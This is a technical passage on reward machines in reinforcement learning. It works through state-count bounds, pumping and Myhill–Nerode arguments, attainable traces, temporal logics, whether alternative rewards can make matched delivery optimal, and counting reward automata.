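There are N + 1 states of the first kind. The second kind has n states for each n, one for each r from 0 to n − 1, which adds 1 + 2 + … + N = N(N + 1)/2. Including z, the total is (N + 1) + N(N + 1)/2 + 1 live states. For N = 10, this is 11 + 55 + 1 = 67 live states, and adding the sink gives 68 states.

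The delivery stage adds only z because it reuses the states b(0, n). All the states are necessary. The b states differ from one another because each pair (r, n) requires a different continuation kʳgⁿf. The states aᵢ with i < N differ from every b state because they allow another m, and a_N differs because it requires N coffees, more than any b state does.

Bester and colleagues plot machine size against the maximum number of mail items for this task. Their counting automaton stays at three non-terminal states, while the reward machine grows with the maximum. They say it grows because it needs a state for each pair of a task stage and a setting of the counters. If every combination of three stages and two counters from 0 to N needed its own state, there would be 3(N + 1)² states. That is also quadratic, but for large N it is about six times the minimum, because many combinations never occur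 and others require the same continuation.

| N | Matched delivery, 2N + 2 | Mail and coffee, minimum | Every stage with every counter setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 48 |
| 10 | 22 | 68 | 363 |
| 20 | 42 | 233 | 1,323 |
| 100 | 202 | 5,153 | 30,603 |

They also report that they needed complex algorithms to generate their reward machines, and that such machines are hard to specify and check. The machine for N = 100 has 5,153 states and would be unreadable as a diagram. But the four rules above generate the machine for any N, and a designer can check the rules without looking at the states.

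When a machine has counters, its number of states also understates how much an agent has to learn. Varricchione et al. (2025) point out that the combined decision process for a counting automaton still grows with the largest values its counters reach.

### A limit on what the agent carries

The limited tasks so far had a maximum total number of items, but a task can also be regular without one. In the balanced task, the agent fetches and returns items in any order and must finish with an empty bag. This task becomes regular if the bag holds at most k items and trying to overfill it counts as a failure.

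The machine needs one state for each possible number of items in the bag, from 0 to k, and a sink. Fetching moves the machine up one state and returning moves it down one. Fetching with a full bag or returning from an empty one leads to the sink. The machine also moves to the sink on f, and outputs 1 if the bag was empty. For k = 2 and the trace ccdcddcdf, the bag holds 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 0 items after the first eight events, so the agent earns the reward after four fetches and four returns.

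This gives the machine k + 1 live states and k + 2 states in all. All are necessary because the continuation dⁱf earns 1 with i items in the bag and 0 with any other number. If the bag has room for ten items, the machine has 12 states and gives the correct reward however many items the agent moves in total.

The earlier proof that the balanced task is non-regular used traces of the form cⁿdⁿf for every n. With a limit of k, traces with n > k no longer earn the reward, because the agent overfills the bag. Intersecting the rewarded traces with the pattern cc\*dd\*f leaves only {cⁿdⁿf : 1 ≤ n ≤ k}, which is finite and therefore regular.

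The limit therefore has to apply to the difference between fetches and returns at every moment, while the total can keep growing. For the same reason, the equal-totals task becomes regular if the agent fails whenever the two counts differ by more than k. It then takes 2k + 1 live states, one for each difference from −k to k. In matched delivery, all the collections come first, so the difference reaches n before the first delivery. Limiting the difference therefore also limits the total.

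A small bag can still require a large machine if the agent must also remember what is in it. In the task with trays and boxes, a machine for a bag that holds up to k items needs 2ᵏ⁺¹ states, which equals the number of classes the unlimited task has within k events.

### Remainders and temporal logic

Designers often write tasks as formulas of a temporal logic and have a program build the automaton. The choice of logic can exclude some regular tasks. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, study a common choice, linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTLf. Its formulas combine propositions with "not", "and", "next" (something holds at the next step) and "until" (one thing holds until another does). These operators can be used to define "eventually", so a formula for at least three visits is "eventually (v and next eventually (v and next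 eventually v))".

LTLf can express thresholds on a count, but not remainders. De Giacomo and Vardi recall that LTLf can describe exactly the star-free languages, which can be built from single steps by union, joining strings in sequence and complement, without the star that repeats a pattern. They list even trace length among the regular properties outside this class.

This is because every star-free language has a number n such that, once a string contains n copies of some section y in a row, adding another copy to the run never changes whether the string is in the language.

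For a language of single-step strings, n = 2 works, because two copies of a non-empty y are too long. A complement can use the same n as the original language, and a union can use the larger of the two. For strings made of a part from A followed by a part from B, with numbers n₁ and n₂, n₁ + n₂ + 1 works. The boundary between the parts cuts through at most one copy of y, so either the first part contains at least n₁ whole copies or the second contains at least n₂. Adding a copy to that part keeps it in its language. By the same count, removing a copy from a longer run also keeps the whole string in the combined language.

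A reward on every third visit breaks this rule. One more v can turn a rewarded trace into an unrewarded one, however long the run of v's already is. So no LTLf formula describes the rewarded traces, although a reward machine with three states can specify them.

De Giacomo and Vardi also call star-free languages "counter-free". The name is confusing here because recognizing such a language can still require counting to ten. A language is counter-free if no string, when repeated, takes its smallest automaton round a cycle of two or more different states. The remainder machine fails this test because repeating the event v takes it from w₀ to w₁, w₂ and back to w₀. The machine for limited matched delivery passes because it never returns to a live state it has left.

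The machine with a carrying limit also passes, even though it can return to earlier states. Repeating a string that adds more items than it removes overfills the bag, and repeating one that removes more than it adds runs the bag empty. A string that adds and removes the same number of items either returns the machine to the state where it started or causes a failure. Repeating a string therefore never takes the machine through a cycle of different states, so LTLf can express a carrying limit of any fixed size.

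With room for one item, the rewarded traces are (cd)\*f. An LTLf formula for them requires the trace to start with c or f, d to come right after every c, c or f to come right after every d, and f to be last. De Giacomo and Vardi list "alternating sequences" among the properties that LTLf cannot express, but they allow the two alternating conditions to hold at the same step. If both always hold, the property reduces to even length. Here c and d never occur at the same step, so LTLf can express the alternation. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that a weaker logic, a fragment with a single temporal operator, cannot define the alternating pattern, because the pattern's smallest automaton returns to states it has left.

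De Giacomo and Vardi propose linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf) to include remainders. LDLf allows regular expressions inside formulas and can describe every regular language. For example, if v stands for a visit and o for any other event, a trace that ends on its third, sixth or ninth visit, and so on, consists of one or more blocks of the form o\*vo\*vo\*v. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018) applies both logics to reinforcement learning, so a designer there can choose LDLf when a task involves remainders.

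A smaller extension adds tests on the position of a step, such as whether its number is divisible by three. According to *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (2026), LTLf with past operators and such tests describes exactly the regular languages in AC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve. This logic can identify every third visit if the trace contains only visits, because each visit's number is then its position. It cannot do so if other events come in between, because a classical result shows that AC⁰ circuits cannot count the ones in a string of bits modulo two or three.

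Remainders may also be hard to learn when the agent cannot see the machine's state. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained agents on hidden automata. For 86 of 103 automata in which no event merges two states (as in a remainder counter), a probe of the trained network largely failed to recover the automaton's state.

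## Which traces the environment can produce, and what the labels report

The proofs so far, and most of the state counts, assume that the agent can produce every string of events. In real environments, many strings are impossible. For example, an agent cannot deliver an item it does not hold or walk through a locked door. A reward machine has to be right only on traces that can occur, so a proof that it fails must show an error on one of those traces.

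### Attainable traces

Xu and colleagues call a trajectory attainable if it starts in the environment's initial state and each of its transitions has a positive probability. A trace is attainable if some attainable trajectory produces it. A machine that specifies the task must reward every attainable trace correctly, even one that occurs once in a billion episodes.

In one experiment, a simulated car has to drive to a goal, stopping for exactly one time unit at intersections on ordinary roads and not stopping on priority roads. In a typical run, the algorithm learned a reward machine that differed from the true one, but both machines give the same rewards on every attainable label sequence, so both specify the task.

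Pumping proofs must also use only traces the environment can produce. Suppose that in matched delivery the agent can deliver only items it holds. Pumping cᵖdᵖf down gives cᵖ⁻ᵏdᵖf, which has more deliveries than collections and so cannot occur. It therefore doesn't matter if a machine outputs 1 on this trace. Pumping up gives cᵖ⁺ᵏdᵖf, which can occur because the agent can leave with k items still in its bag. The proof therefore works if the refuter pumps up.

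In some environments, neither pumping up nor pumping down gives a trace that an agent can produce. Suppose the exit gate stays shut until the agent has collected some items and then delivered exactly as many. The event f then occurs only at the end of a trace cⁿdⁿf, so a machine with a single state can specify the task by outputting 1 on f and 0 on everything else. The machine also outputs 1 on ccdf, but no agent can produce that trace. The rewarded traces that an agent can produce still form the non-regular language {cⁿdⁿf : n ≥ 1}, so non-regularity alone does not rule out a reward machine.

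### A test that uses only attainable traces

The class argument needs only a small correction. To show that no finite-state reward machine specifies a task, it is enough to find infinitely many histories such that any two of them, g and h, have a continuation z for which

- gz and hz are both attainable,
- the task assigns different rewards to gz and hz.

The earlier pigeonhole argument applies here too. Among any m + 1 of these histories, two, g and h, lead a machine with m states to the same state. The machine is then wrong on gz or hz, both of which can occur.

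If the agent can deliver only what it holds, the histories c, cc, ccc and so on pass this test. For i < j, the continuation dⁱf can follow both cⁱ and cʲ, and it earns 1 after cⁱ and 0 after cʲ. The continuation dʲf would not work, because it cannot follow cⁱ. With the exit gate, the histories fail the test, as they should, because the gate is still shut after cʲdⁱ, so dⁱf can follow cⁱ but not cʲ.

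The proof uses at most m + 1 histories at once, so it also works if there are arbitrarily large finite sets of such histories, even if no single infinite set contains them all.

### Why histories no longer fall into classes

When every string can occur, equivalence is transitive, which lets it sort histories into Myhill–Nerode classes. When the environment can't produce every string, the nearest substitute is to call two histories compatible if no continuation that can follow both distinguishes them. Compatibility is not transitive, so it may not sort histories into classes.

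Suppose an episode of matched delivery can contain any string of up to seven events. The history ddddd leaves room for only two more events, and no continuation of two or fewer events earns a reward after cc, ccc or ddddd. So ddddd is compatible with both cc and ccc. But cc and ccc are incompatible with each other, because ddf earns 1 after cc and 0 after ccc.

The same relation appears in circuit design. In *Minimization and Synthesis of the Tail in Sequential Compositions of Mealy machines*, Larrauri and Bloem (2021) study pairs of machines in which the second reads only what the first outputs. A replacement for the second machine has to be correct only on sequences the first can output, just as a reward machine has to be correct only on traces from its environment. They describe compatibility as "symmetric and reflexive, but not necessarily transitive".

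Without classes, a designer who wants the smallest machine must choose which compatible histories share a state, and one choice can rule out another. Renkin, Schlehuber-Caissier and colleagues (2022) recall in *Effective Reductions of Mealy Machines* that this makes minimisation NP-complete, although an efficient algorithm exists when every input matters.

The test for impossibility avoids the problem because it requires a distinguishing continuation for every pair of histories in the set, rather than inferring anything about one pair from another. No two of these histories can then share a state, however the machine treats histories outside the set. Renkin and colleagues use a finite form of the same argument to shorten their search for small machines. If they find k pairwise incompatible states, every correct replacement has at least k states, so they need not try fewer. The minimum may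 be higher than k.

Automata theorists call a task of this kind a promise problem: an automaton must answer correctly on a promised set of inputs and may do anything on the rest. Some promise problems are still beyond deterministic finite automata. *Promise problems solved by quantum and classical finite automata* (2014) gives one that a quantum finite automaton recognises exactly and no deterministic finite automaton recognises. Geffert (2014), in *Classical Automata on Promise Problems*, recalls a family of promise problems over a one-letter alphabet that need only a single qubit, although no fixed number of states lets deterministic automata solve the whole family.

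### Finite environments

If the environment has finitely many states, its attainable traces form a regular language. We can build a nondeterministic finite automaton that accepts these traces by drawing an arrow between environment states for every transition with positive probability, labelling the arrow with the event, and ignoring the actions. Every state of the automaton is accepting. Larrauri and Bloem use this construction to describe what their first machine can output.

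Suppose a reward machine specifies a task in a finite environment. The attainable traces with reward r are the intersection of K(r) and the set of attainable traces. Both are regular languages, so their intersection is regular. To prove that no reward machine specifies a task in a finite environment, it is therefore enough to show that the attainable rewarded traces form a non-regular language, even if the proof pumps a trace into one that cannot occur. The exit gate does not contradict this, because an environment that opens the gate correctly for every n must track an unbounded number and so has infinitely many states.

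In the maze task, the agent must return from the treasure along the path it came by. No finite-state reward machine can specify this task, even in a corridor of four cells with the start at one end and the treasure at the other. The earlier proof compared arbitrary outward paths, but in a real maze the treasure has a fixed place and many of those paths miss it. In the corridor, the agent can step back and forth between the two middle cells any number of times on the way out. Two outward paths with i and j such detours, where i < j, both end at the treasure, so the agent can make the return trip with i detours after either one. That trip retraces the first path but not the second, so the machine must be in different states after the two paths. Because the number of detours has no limit, the machine would need infinitely many states.

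### LetterEnv and its rule for N

LetterEnv is the grid world in Bester and colleagues' counting task. The letter A turns into B after the agent sees it N times, and the rewarded traces are AᴺBCᴺ. The agent observes its own position and the letter there, but not N.

The proof compares the histories AⁱB and AʲB, with i < j. The agent can visit C any number of times, so Cⁱ can follow either history, earning a reward of 1 after AⁱB and 0 after AʲB. Both histories can occur if N = i and N = j each have positive probability. The proof therefore requires infinitely many possible values of N, but they need not be equally likely.

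Bester and colleagues say to choose N uniformly from all natural numbers. No such distribution exists, so their rule does not determine which traces the environment can produce. If N is instead drawn uniformly from the integers 1 to some maximum M, a reward machine with 2M + 2 states specifies the task.

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* describes a rule that works, in an environment taken from the latest version of Bester's public code. Each time the agent sees A, the letter changes to B with probability 1/2. So N = n has probability 1/2ⁿ, which is never zero, so every N can occur and the proof holds. The environment is also finite, because it has to store only the agent's position and whether the letter has changed, not how often the agent has seen A.

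Under this rule, N averages 2 and exceeds 10 in only one episode in 1,024. A reward machine with 22 states could give the correct rewards in all the other episodes. It would not specify the task by the definition, because a trace counts as attainable however rare it is, but a designer might reasonably settle for it.

### Counts that are already in the environment state

A general reward machine can read a count directly from the environment state. If that state includes the number of items in the agent's bag, and the agent can return only what it holds, a single machine state is enough for the balanced task. Its reward function gives 1 for finishing with an empty bag and 0 otherwise.

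The displayed number has to be the right one, though. If LetterEnv's state displayed N from the start, the machine would still have to count the C's. For a given N, the histories AᴺBCⁱ with i from 0 to N − 1 each leave a different number of C's to go, so they require N different machine states. Since N has no upper limit, no finite machine is enough. Two histories with different values of N have no continuation in common here, because every transition displays N. This environment therefore has no infinite set of pairwise distinguishable histories, and the proof has to use larger and larger finite sets.

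### A label for an empty bag

A simple reward machine reads only labels, but the labelling function can depend on the environment state, so one extra label may be enough for the machine to specify the task. In matched delivery, suppose the agent can deliver only items it holds, and a delivery that empties the bag is labelled e ("bag empty") instead of d. The trace ccddf then becomes ccdef. The following four-state machine specifies the task for every n. A dash marks an event that cannot occur.

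| State | on c | on d | on e | on f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| collecting | collecting | delivering | done | t |
| delivering | t | delivering | done | t |
| done | t | – | – | t, reward 1 |
| t, finished or failed | t | t | t | t |

The old proof fails because the continuation it uses to distinguish two histories can't occur after both. For i < j, the continuation dⁱ⁻¹ef can follow cⁱ but not cʲ, because after j collections the ith delivery leaves something in the bag and is therefore labeled d rather than e. No continuation possible after both histories distinguishes them, so they can share a state.

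The rewarded traces now have the form cⁿdⁿ⁻¹ef, and they still form a non-regular language. The machine outputs 1 on the larger language c\*d\*ef, which is regular. The two languages differ only on traces that cannot occur, which someone writing a careless pumping proof would miss.

The environment now does the counting, and it needs infinitely many states if n is unlimited. In a finite environment, the attainable traces would form a regular language, and so would the attainable traces that match c\*d\*ef. With unlimited n, the matching traces are exactly cⁿdⁿ⁻¹ef with n ≥ 1, which do not form a regular language. A finite environment must therefore limit how many items the bag can hold. The label is still useful with such a limit. If the agent can collect at most ten items, the machine has four states instead of 22.

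Every impossibility result about reward machines depends on the chosen set of labels. A designer could add a label for "the agent has just completed the task correctly", and one machine state would then be enough for any task with rewards 0 and 1. The labelling function would contain the whole specification, which would still be difficult to write.

### Milestone predicates in CEDAR

*CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) uses labels of this kind to control an agent in Minecraft. A language model classifies sample event sequences by whether they fit an instruction, and a learning algorithm builds finite automata from the results. Some events are predicates computed from the game's state, such as "it is night" or "the agent has three cobblestones". The game tracks the inventory, so the automaton only has to react when the agent reaches the threshold.

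The paper argues that the successful traces of a subtask form a regular language if finite milestone predicates cover every numerical condition the subtask needs and the subtask succeeds or fails within some fixed number H of events. The limit H alone is enough for regularity, because a finite alphabet has only finitely many strings of length at most H. The predicates put the necessary information into the trace and help keep the automata small. The automaton for mining diamonds has seven states and the one for sleeping at night has nine. Their combination has 17 reachable states out of a possible 63.

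Predicates can also make a limit unnecessary. With the predicate "bag empty", which is the negation of the milestone "has at least one item", four states were enough for every n.

An automaton can count to three on its own if every pick-up is an event and the agent never loses any cobblestones. In that case, Chen and colleagues' claim that a task requiring three cobblestones needs a predicate for that milestone is too strong. The task is harder if the agent uses up cobblestones along the way, because the number of pick-ups no longer determines how many it holds. The language model can select from 1,429 existing symbols but cannot create a new sensor. If it leaves out a predicate that the task needs, the automaton may accept failed attempts. Running the automaton in the game sometimes exposes the omission, but Chen and colleagues do not guarantee that it will. They also place unbounded counting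 outside the method's scope.

### The objection that every real episode is finite

Every episode run in practice ends. If no episode has more than H events, only finitely many traces can occur, and a reward machine with one state for each trace can specify any task. On this view, the impossibility theorem never applies to a real agent.

The experiments on more powerful machines lend the objection some support. Bester and colleagues remark that no reward machine expresses the LetterEnv task, but a page later they limit episodes to H steps. They then cap every counter at H times the largest amount that one transition can add to it. Their machine for LetterEnv has two non-terminal states and one counter that rises by at most 1 per transition, so with H = 100 there are at most 2 × 101 = 202 combinations of state and counter value. An ordinary reward machine with one state for each combination,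 plus an end state, could give the same rewards in every episode, so a reward machine can express the task under this restriction. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* likewise uses the episode length to limit its stack when it compares the sizes of policies.

But the theorem rules out only a single machine that works for all n. For any fixed episode limit H, a suitable machine exists, though it will fail on some longer episode. This matters when the limit is set for convenience in training and isn't part of the task. For example, one experiment with pushdown reward machines trains agents on four deliveries per episode and tests them on eight. A reward machine that covered only the training episodes would be no use in the test.

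The argument still gives a lower bound when H is fixed, because k pairwise distinguishable histories require k states. For example, matched delivery with at most seven events has room for three collections and three deliveries. The earlier machine for this case had eight states, but the time limit makes one unnecessary. The histories cc and cccd both earn the reward if ddf follows. Only cdddf could distinguish them, but after cccd it would bring the episode to nine events. The two histories can therefore share a state, which leaves seven. In general, an odd limit of H events, with H at least 5, requires exactly H states.

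A reward machine whose number of states grows in proportion to the episode's length is often small enough to be practical. The task with trays and boxes, where the agent must return items in reverse order, needs a much larger machine. With a limit of 41 events, the agent can fetch 20 items, in any of 2²⁰ sequences of trays and boxes. For any two of these sequences, the correct return trip for one is possible but wrong after the other. The machine therefore needs a different state after each one, which makes more than a million states, compared with 41 for matched delivery under the same limit.

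## Whether other rewards could make the balanced behaviour optimal

The earlier proofs show that no finite-state reward machine outputs the intended rewards for matched delivery. But a designer usually uses rewards only as a means of getting certain behaviour from an agent. A machine that outputs quite different rewards would therefore suffice if the traces with the highest return were exactly the matched ones, cⁿdⁿf with n ≥ 1.

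### A return that counts

Other rewards might make the balanced behaviour optimal, because the return is a sum and can grow without limit. Suppose a machine with one state outputs +1 on c, −1 on d and 0 on f. Without discounting, the return of a finished episode is the number of collections minus the number of deliveries, which is the number of items the agent still holds. The return is zero exactly when the two totals are equal, and the traces with equal totals form a non-regular set. The machine has no memory, so the count comes entirely from adding up the rewards.

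A machine with four states can use the same trick to pick out only the matched traces. It uses its states to track the order of events and adds ½ the first time the agent breaks the order or finishes without collecting anything. All other outputs are whole numbers, so the return of an episode that includes the ½ can never be zero.

However, a learner maximises its return rather than testing whether it equals zero. Under the one-state machine, cᵏf earns k, so one more collection always increases the return and no trace is optimal. With the signs reversed, an agent that can deliver freely has a reason to keep delivering forever. Discounting also makes the zero test unreliable, because a balanced trace can then have a nonzero return. For example, with γ = 0.9 and one step per event, ccddf earns 1 + 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729 = 0.361.

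### The exchange argument

Other rewards do no better, by an argument derived here from the pigeonhole principle. Suppose the agent delivers from a large shared stock, so it can deliver any number of items whatever it has collected. The argument assumes that:

- the machine has finitely many states,
- the agent can reliably produce any trace it chooses,
- the agent maximises its return, with a discount factor γ that is above 0 and at most 1,
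- whenever cⁱ and cʲ lead to the same machine state, they also leave the environment in the same state.

Suppose every matched trace is optimal, with return V. A machine with m states must reach the same state after two of the histories c, cc, …, cᵐ⁺¹, say cⁱ and cʲ with i ≠ j.

Let Wₘ now be the return that dᵐf earns from that shared state, counting its first step as undiscounted. Wₘ is the same after cⁱ as after cʲ, because the machine and the environment are in the same states. Let Gᵢ be the return the agent earns during cⁱ, and tᵢ the number of steps cⁱ takes. Then cⁱdᵐf earns Gᵢ + γ^(tᵢ)Wₘ in total, and replacing i with j gives the total for cʲdᵐf.

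If Wⱼ ≥ Wᵢ, the agent can collect i items and deliver j. The trace cⁱdʲf earns at least as much as cⁱdⁱf, so it earns at least V. If Wⱼ < Wᵢ, the agent can collect j items and deliver i. The trace cʲdⁱf earns more than cʲdʲf, so it earns more than V. Either way, an unmatched trace earns at least as much as the matched ones. Hence no finite-state machine makes exactly the matched traces optimal, with or without discounting.

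For example, suppose a machine is in the same state after three collections as after four, like the eight-state machine that counts to three. Its designer wants c³d³f and c⁴d⁴f to earn 10 each, without discounting. If the first three collections earn 4 in total, W₃ must be 6. The designer can still choose the reward for the fourth collection, which determines W₄.

| Reward for the fourth c | W₃ | W₄ | c³d³f | c⁴d⁴f | c³d⁴f | c⁴d³f |
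|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| +2 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 12 |

If the designer penalises the fourth collection, the fourth delivery must earn a larger reward to compensate, and an agent that has collected only three items can earn that reward too. With a bonus for the fourth collection, the agent takes the bonus and then makes only three deliveries. The best the designer can achieve is a four-way tie. With γ = 0.9 and one step per event, the tie occurs when the fourth collection earns about 0.82 instead of 0.

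The argument uses only two matched traces at a time, so it also gives a bound when n has a limit N. The histories c, cc, …, cᴺ must all lead to different states, so the machine needs at least N states. In *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, a finite reward machine can represent the task for any single N but not for all N at once. Under the assumptions above, the same is true of making the right behaviour optimal.

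### When the agent chooses n

The argument depends heavily on the requirement that every matched trace be optimal. If a designer needs only one of them to be optimal, the earlier four-state machine that rewards only cdf is enough.

This way out is unavailable when chance determines n. Suppose a conveyor belt hands the agent n items with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the agent chooses only how many to deliver from the stock before it finishes. It should always deliver n. The argument here is simpler than the exchange argument because the returns earned while collecting don't matter, and the best return may differ between values of n. If cⁱ and cʲ lead to the same pair of machine and environment states, the agent faces the same returns W₀, W₁, W₂, … after both, so any number of deliveries that is best after cⁱ is also best after cʲ.

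If the machine merges all n ≥ 3 and W₃ is the largest entry in the list, an optimal agent delivers three items whenever it receives three or more. It is wrong whenever n is at least 4, which happens in one episode in eight.

An agent that remembers n perfectly does no better, because the reward depends on the history only through the machine state. Methods such as *RM-VLM* (2026), which builds reward machines from task descriptions in ordinary language, therefore base the policy on only the environment state and the machine state. Adding n as an input would let the policy deliver the right number, but some wrong number would always earn at least as much reward. In the middle row of the table, the two tie.

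A different problem arises when the count does affect later rewards and the policy cannot see it. In the box-delivery example in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*, one machine state covers every number of undelivered boxes, and the machine's rules also depend on a numeric variable. According to the paper, an agent cannot learn a policy directly from this machine because one state stands for several stages of the task. Remembering the count would help the agent tell those stages apart.

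Random rewards don't avoid the exchange argument either. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) generalises reward machines to represent noisy rewards. If the distribution of each reward depends only on the machine state and the event, the argument still holds with Gᵢ and Wₘ as expected returns.

### When the environment stops the agent from delivering too much

The assumption about the environment state matters. Without the shared stock, the agent can deliver only items it holds, and a machine with one state can make it optimal to fetch and return items in any order and finish with an empty bag. The machine outputs −1 for each fetch, +1 for each return and 0 for finishing. Without discounting, an agent that finishes with k items in its bag earns −k, so the highest possible total reward is 0, and the agent earns it exactly when the bag is empty.

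So a machine with one state makes exactly the balanced traces optimal, for any number of items. Matched delivery needs a few more states, to penalise the agent for breaking the order or finishing without collecting anything. No label shows what is in the bag, and the machine never determines it.

The exchange argument fails because cⁱ and cʲ leave different numbers of items in the bag. For i < j, returning j items earns more than returning i, but an agent that has fetched only i items cannot return j. The trace that would have exploited the machine therefore cannot occur in this environment.

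No finite-state machine can succeed in the stepwise sense in this environment, because an agent can always leave with items in its bag and the machine must then withhold the reward. A machine can therefore fail in this sense and still make the balanced behaviour optimal. Where the environment already prevents one of the two possible errors, a designer needs only to discourage the other, and a constant reward per item can do that without counting.

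The one-state solution is sensitive to discounting, though. With γ below 1, the later reward of +1 for returning an item doesn't fully offset the −1 for fetching it. One fetch and one return earn −1 + γ, which is negative, so the agent does best to finish at once with an empty bag.

### Tasks as acceptable policies

The question of which behaviours a reward can make optimal has its own literature, which mostly concerns ordinary Markovian rewards. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, separate the task a designer has in mind from the reward that conveys it to an agent. They consider three kinds of task:

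- a set of acceptable policies,
- a partial ordering of policies, from better to worse,
- a partial ordering of trajectories of some fixed length.

A reward function realises a task of either of the first two kinds if the policies' expected returns from the start state satisfy the task's constraints. It realises an ordering of trajectories if the trajectories' returns satisfy them. For a set of acceptable policies, the stricter version of the constraint requires every acceptable policy to be optimal and every other policy to have a lower value. The looser version lets the acceptable policies differ in value, as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable policy.

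The stricter version requires exactly the matched traces to be optimal. A finite machine cannot satisfy the looser version either. After cⁱ, delivering i items must earn more than delivering j, so Wᵢ > Wⱼ. After cʲ the reverse must hold, so Wⱼ > Wᵢ. These inequalities contradict each other, which also rules out any ordering of behaviours that places these two matched traces above the corresponding unmatched ones.

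Abel and colleagues prove that for each kind of task there are cases no Markovian reward realises. Their closest precedent for the exchange argument is an environment with two states and two actions in each, where the acceptable policies are the two that choose a different action in each state. Any reward that makes both optimal also makes the two unacceptable policies optimal. The action in the first state corresponds to how many items the agent chooses to collect, and the action in the second to how many it chooses to deliver.

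For each setting in their experiments, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markovian rewards could realise only some of the sets, and they could realise fewer as the policies within a set became less alike. They also show that a task can be realisable in each of several environments even when no single reward function realises it in all of them, much as each limit on n has its own reward machine.

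Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, point out that these restrictions concern rewards that are Markovian in the same state space as the policies. A reward machine enlarges that space. For instance, no Markovian reward on grid positions realises "always move in the same direction", one of Abel and colleagues' examples. A reward machine with five states can store the agent's first direction and pay for each later move that agrees with it. (Policies that differ only in cells the agent never reaches still tie, because no return depends on those cells.)

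### Tasks as orderings of policies

In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of stating an objective, including reward machines, by the policy orderings each can induce. One formalism expresses another if, in every finite environment, it can induce every ordering that the other can. They prefer orderings to optimal policies partly because training often stops short of the optimum, and an ordering can still be used to compare imperfect policies.

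Reward machines rank above Markovian rewards on this measure. A machine with one state can reproduce any Markovian reward, and machines with more states can express tasks that no Markovian reward can. Subramani and colleagues prove this with a version of the two-state example. Each action leads to the other environment state, the episode starts in either state with equal probability, and the policies that alternate between actions A and B should rank above those that repeat one action. Their machine records the last action and gives a reward of 1 whenever the next one differs. The alternating policies have a return of γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 for γ = 0.9, and the repeating ones have a return of 0.

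In that example, remembering one of two actions removes the conflict. Matched delivery has the same kind of conflict for every pair of numbers i and j, and a machine can remove them all only by giving each number its own state.

Reward machines are less expressive than arbitrary functions from trajectories to real numbers. Subramani and colleagues prove that these functions are no more expressive than "inner nonlinear Markov rewards", which apply a function f to the return of each trajectory before taking the average. The zero test from the one-state example is such an objective, with f equal to 1 at zero and 0 elsewhere. An agent that maximised the average of f would have a reason to balance its totals, but a reward machine has no way to apply a function to the whole return. The proof uses discounted returns and chooses rewards that give every trajectory a different return, so that f can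 identify the trajectory. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that a computer with limited precision cannot always tell these returns apart.

One example separates reward machines from more expressive formalisms without any counting. The agent can stay in a safe state or move to a trap it never leaves. The desired ordering ranks policies that never move to the trap first and all other policies equally below them, however small their chance of moving there. A formula of linear temporal logic induces this ordering, since over an infinite episode even a tiny chance per step makes the trap certain. Under a reward machine with discounting, a tiny change in the policy changes its value only slightly, so the value cannot drop suddenly when the chance rises above zero, however many states the machine has.

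Like Abel and colleagues, Subramani and colleagues consider only stationary policies, which choose an action from the current environment state alone. If that state doesn't show how many items the agent has collected, "deliver as many as you collected" is not a stationary policy, so neither paper's comparison includes it. Subramani and colleagues extend all their negative results and some of their positive ones to policies that may use the whole history, but leave several comparisons open.

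Using several rewards at once brings back the zero test in another form. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) extends Abel and colleagues' work to rewards with several components, where a policy is acceptable if its return in each component is above a given bound. It shows that every set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some reward of this kind. Two components are enough to require equal totals of c and d. One gives +1 for c and −1 for d, the other gives the reverse, and both undiscounted returns must exceed −½. Since the returns are whole numbers that add up to zero, both must be zero.

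This works when each policy produces a single trace. When chance is involved, the bounds apply to expected returns, so a policy that delivers one item too many in half of episodes and one too few in the other half would also satisfy them.

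## Machines with a counter, a stack or stored variables

A finite reward machine fails on matched delivery because it runs out of states, so the obvious remedy is more memory. Researchers have extended reward machines with counters, with a stack, and with variables that store numbers. Each extension can specify matched delivery for every n, but they differ in which of the other balanced tasks they can specify.

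Both impossibility proofs start with a machine that returns to an earlier state while reading a run of c's, and from then on treats the shorter and longer runs alike. With a counter, the machine's future outputs depend on its configuration (u, n), where u is its state and n is its counter value. It still has finitely many states, so they repeat, but n can differ each time. Because there are infinitely many possible configurations, the pigeonhole principle no longer guarantees two histories that the machine must treat alike.

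Half of the class theorem still holds with "configuration" in place of "state". Two histories that lead to the same configuration produce the same outputs under every continuation. A correct machine therefore needs at least one configuration for each Myhill–Nerode class, so the earlier class counts give lower bounds on the memory these machines need.

### Counting reward automata

Bester and colleagues define a counting reward automaton as a machine with finitely many states and a fixed number k of counters, each of which holds a whole number that never falls below zero. The transition function is

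δ : U × (Σ ∪ {ε}) × {0, 1}ᵏ → (U ∪ F) × ℤᵏ,

where U contains the working states, F the terminal states and Σ the events. The symbol ε stands for a silent step, in which the machine moves without reading an event. The k bits are the results of a zero test, which gives 0 for a counter at zero and 1 for any other value. From the state, the event and these bits, the machine determines its next state and a fixed amount to add to each counter. A second function uses the same inputs to determine the reward.

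A transition can test whether a counter is zero but cannot depend directly on whether it holds 3 or 4, which keeps the machine's description finite. Two working states and one counter are enough for matched delivery.

| State | Event | Counter before | Change | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| collecting | c | any | +1 | collecting | 0 |
| collecting | d | not zero | −1 | delivering | 0 |
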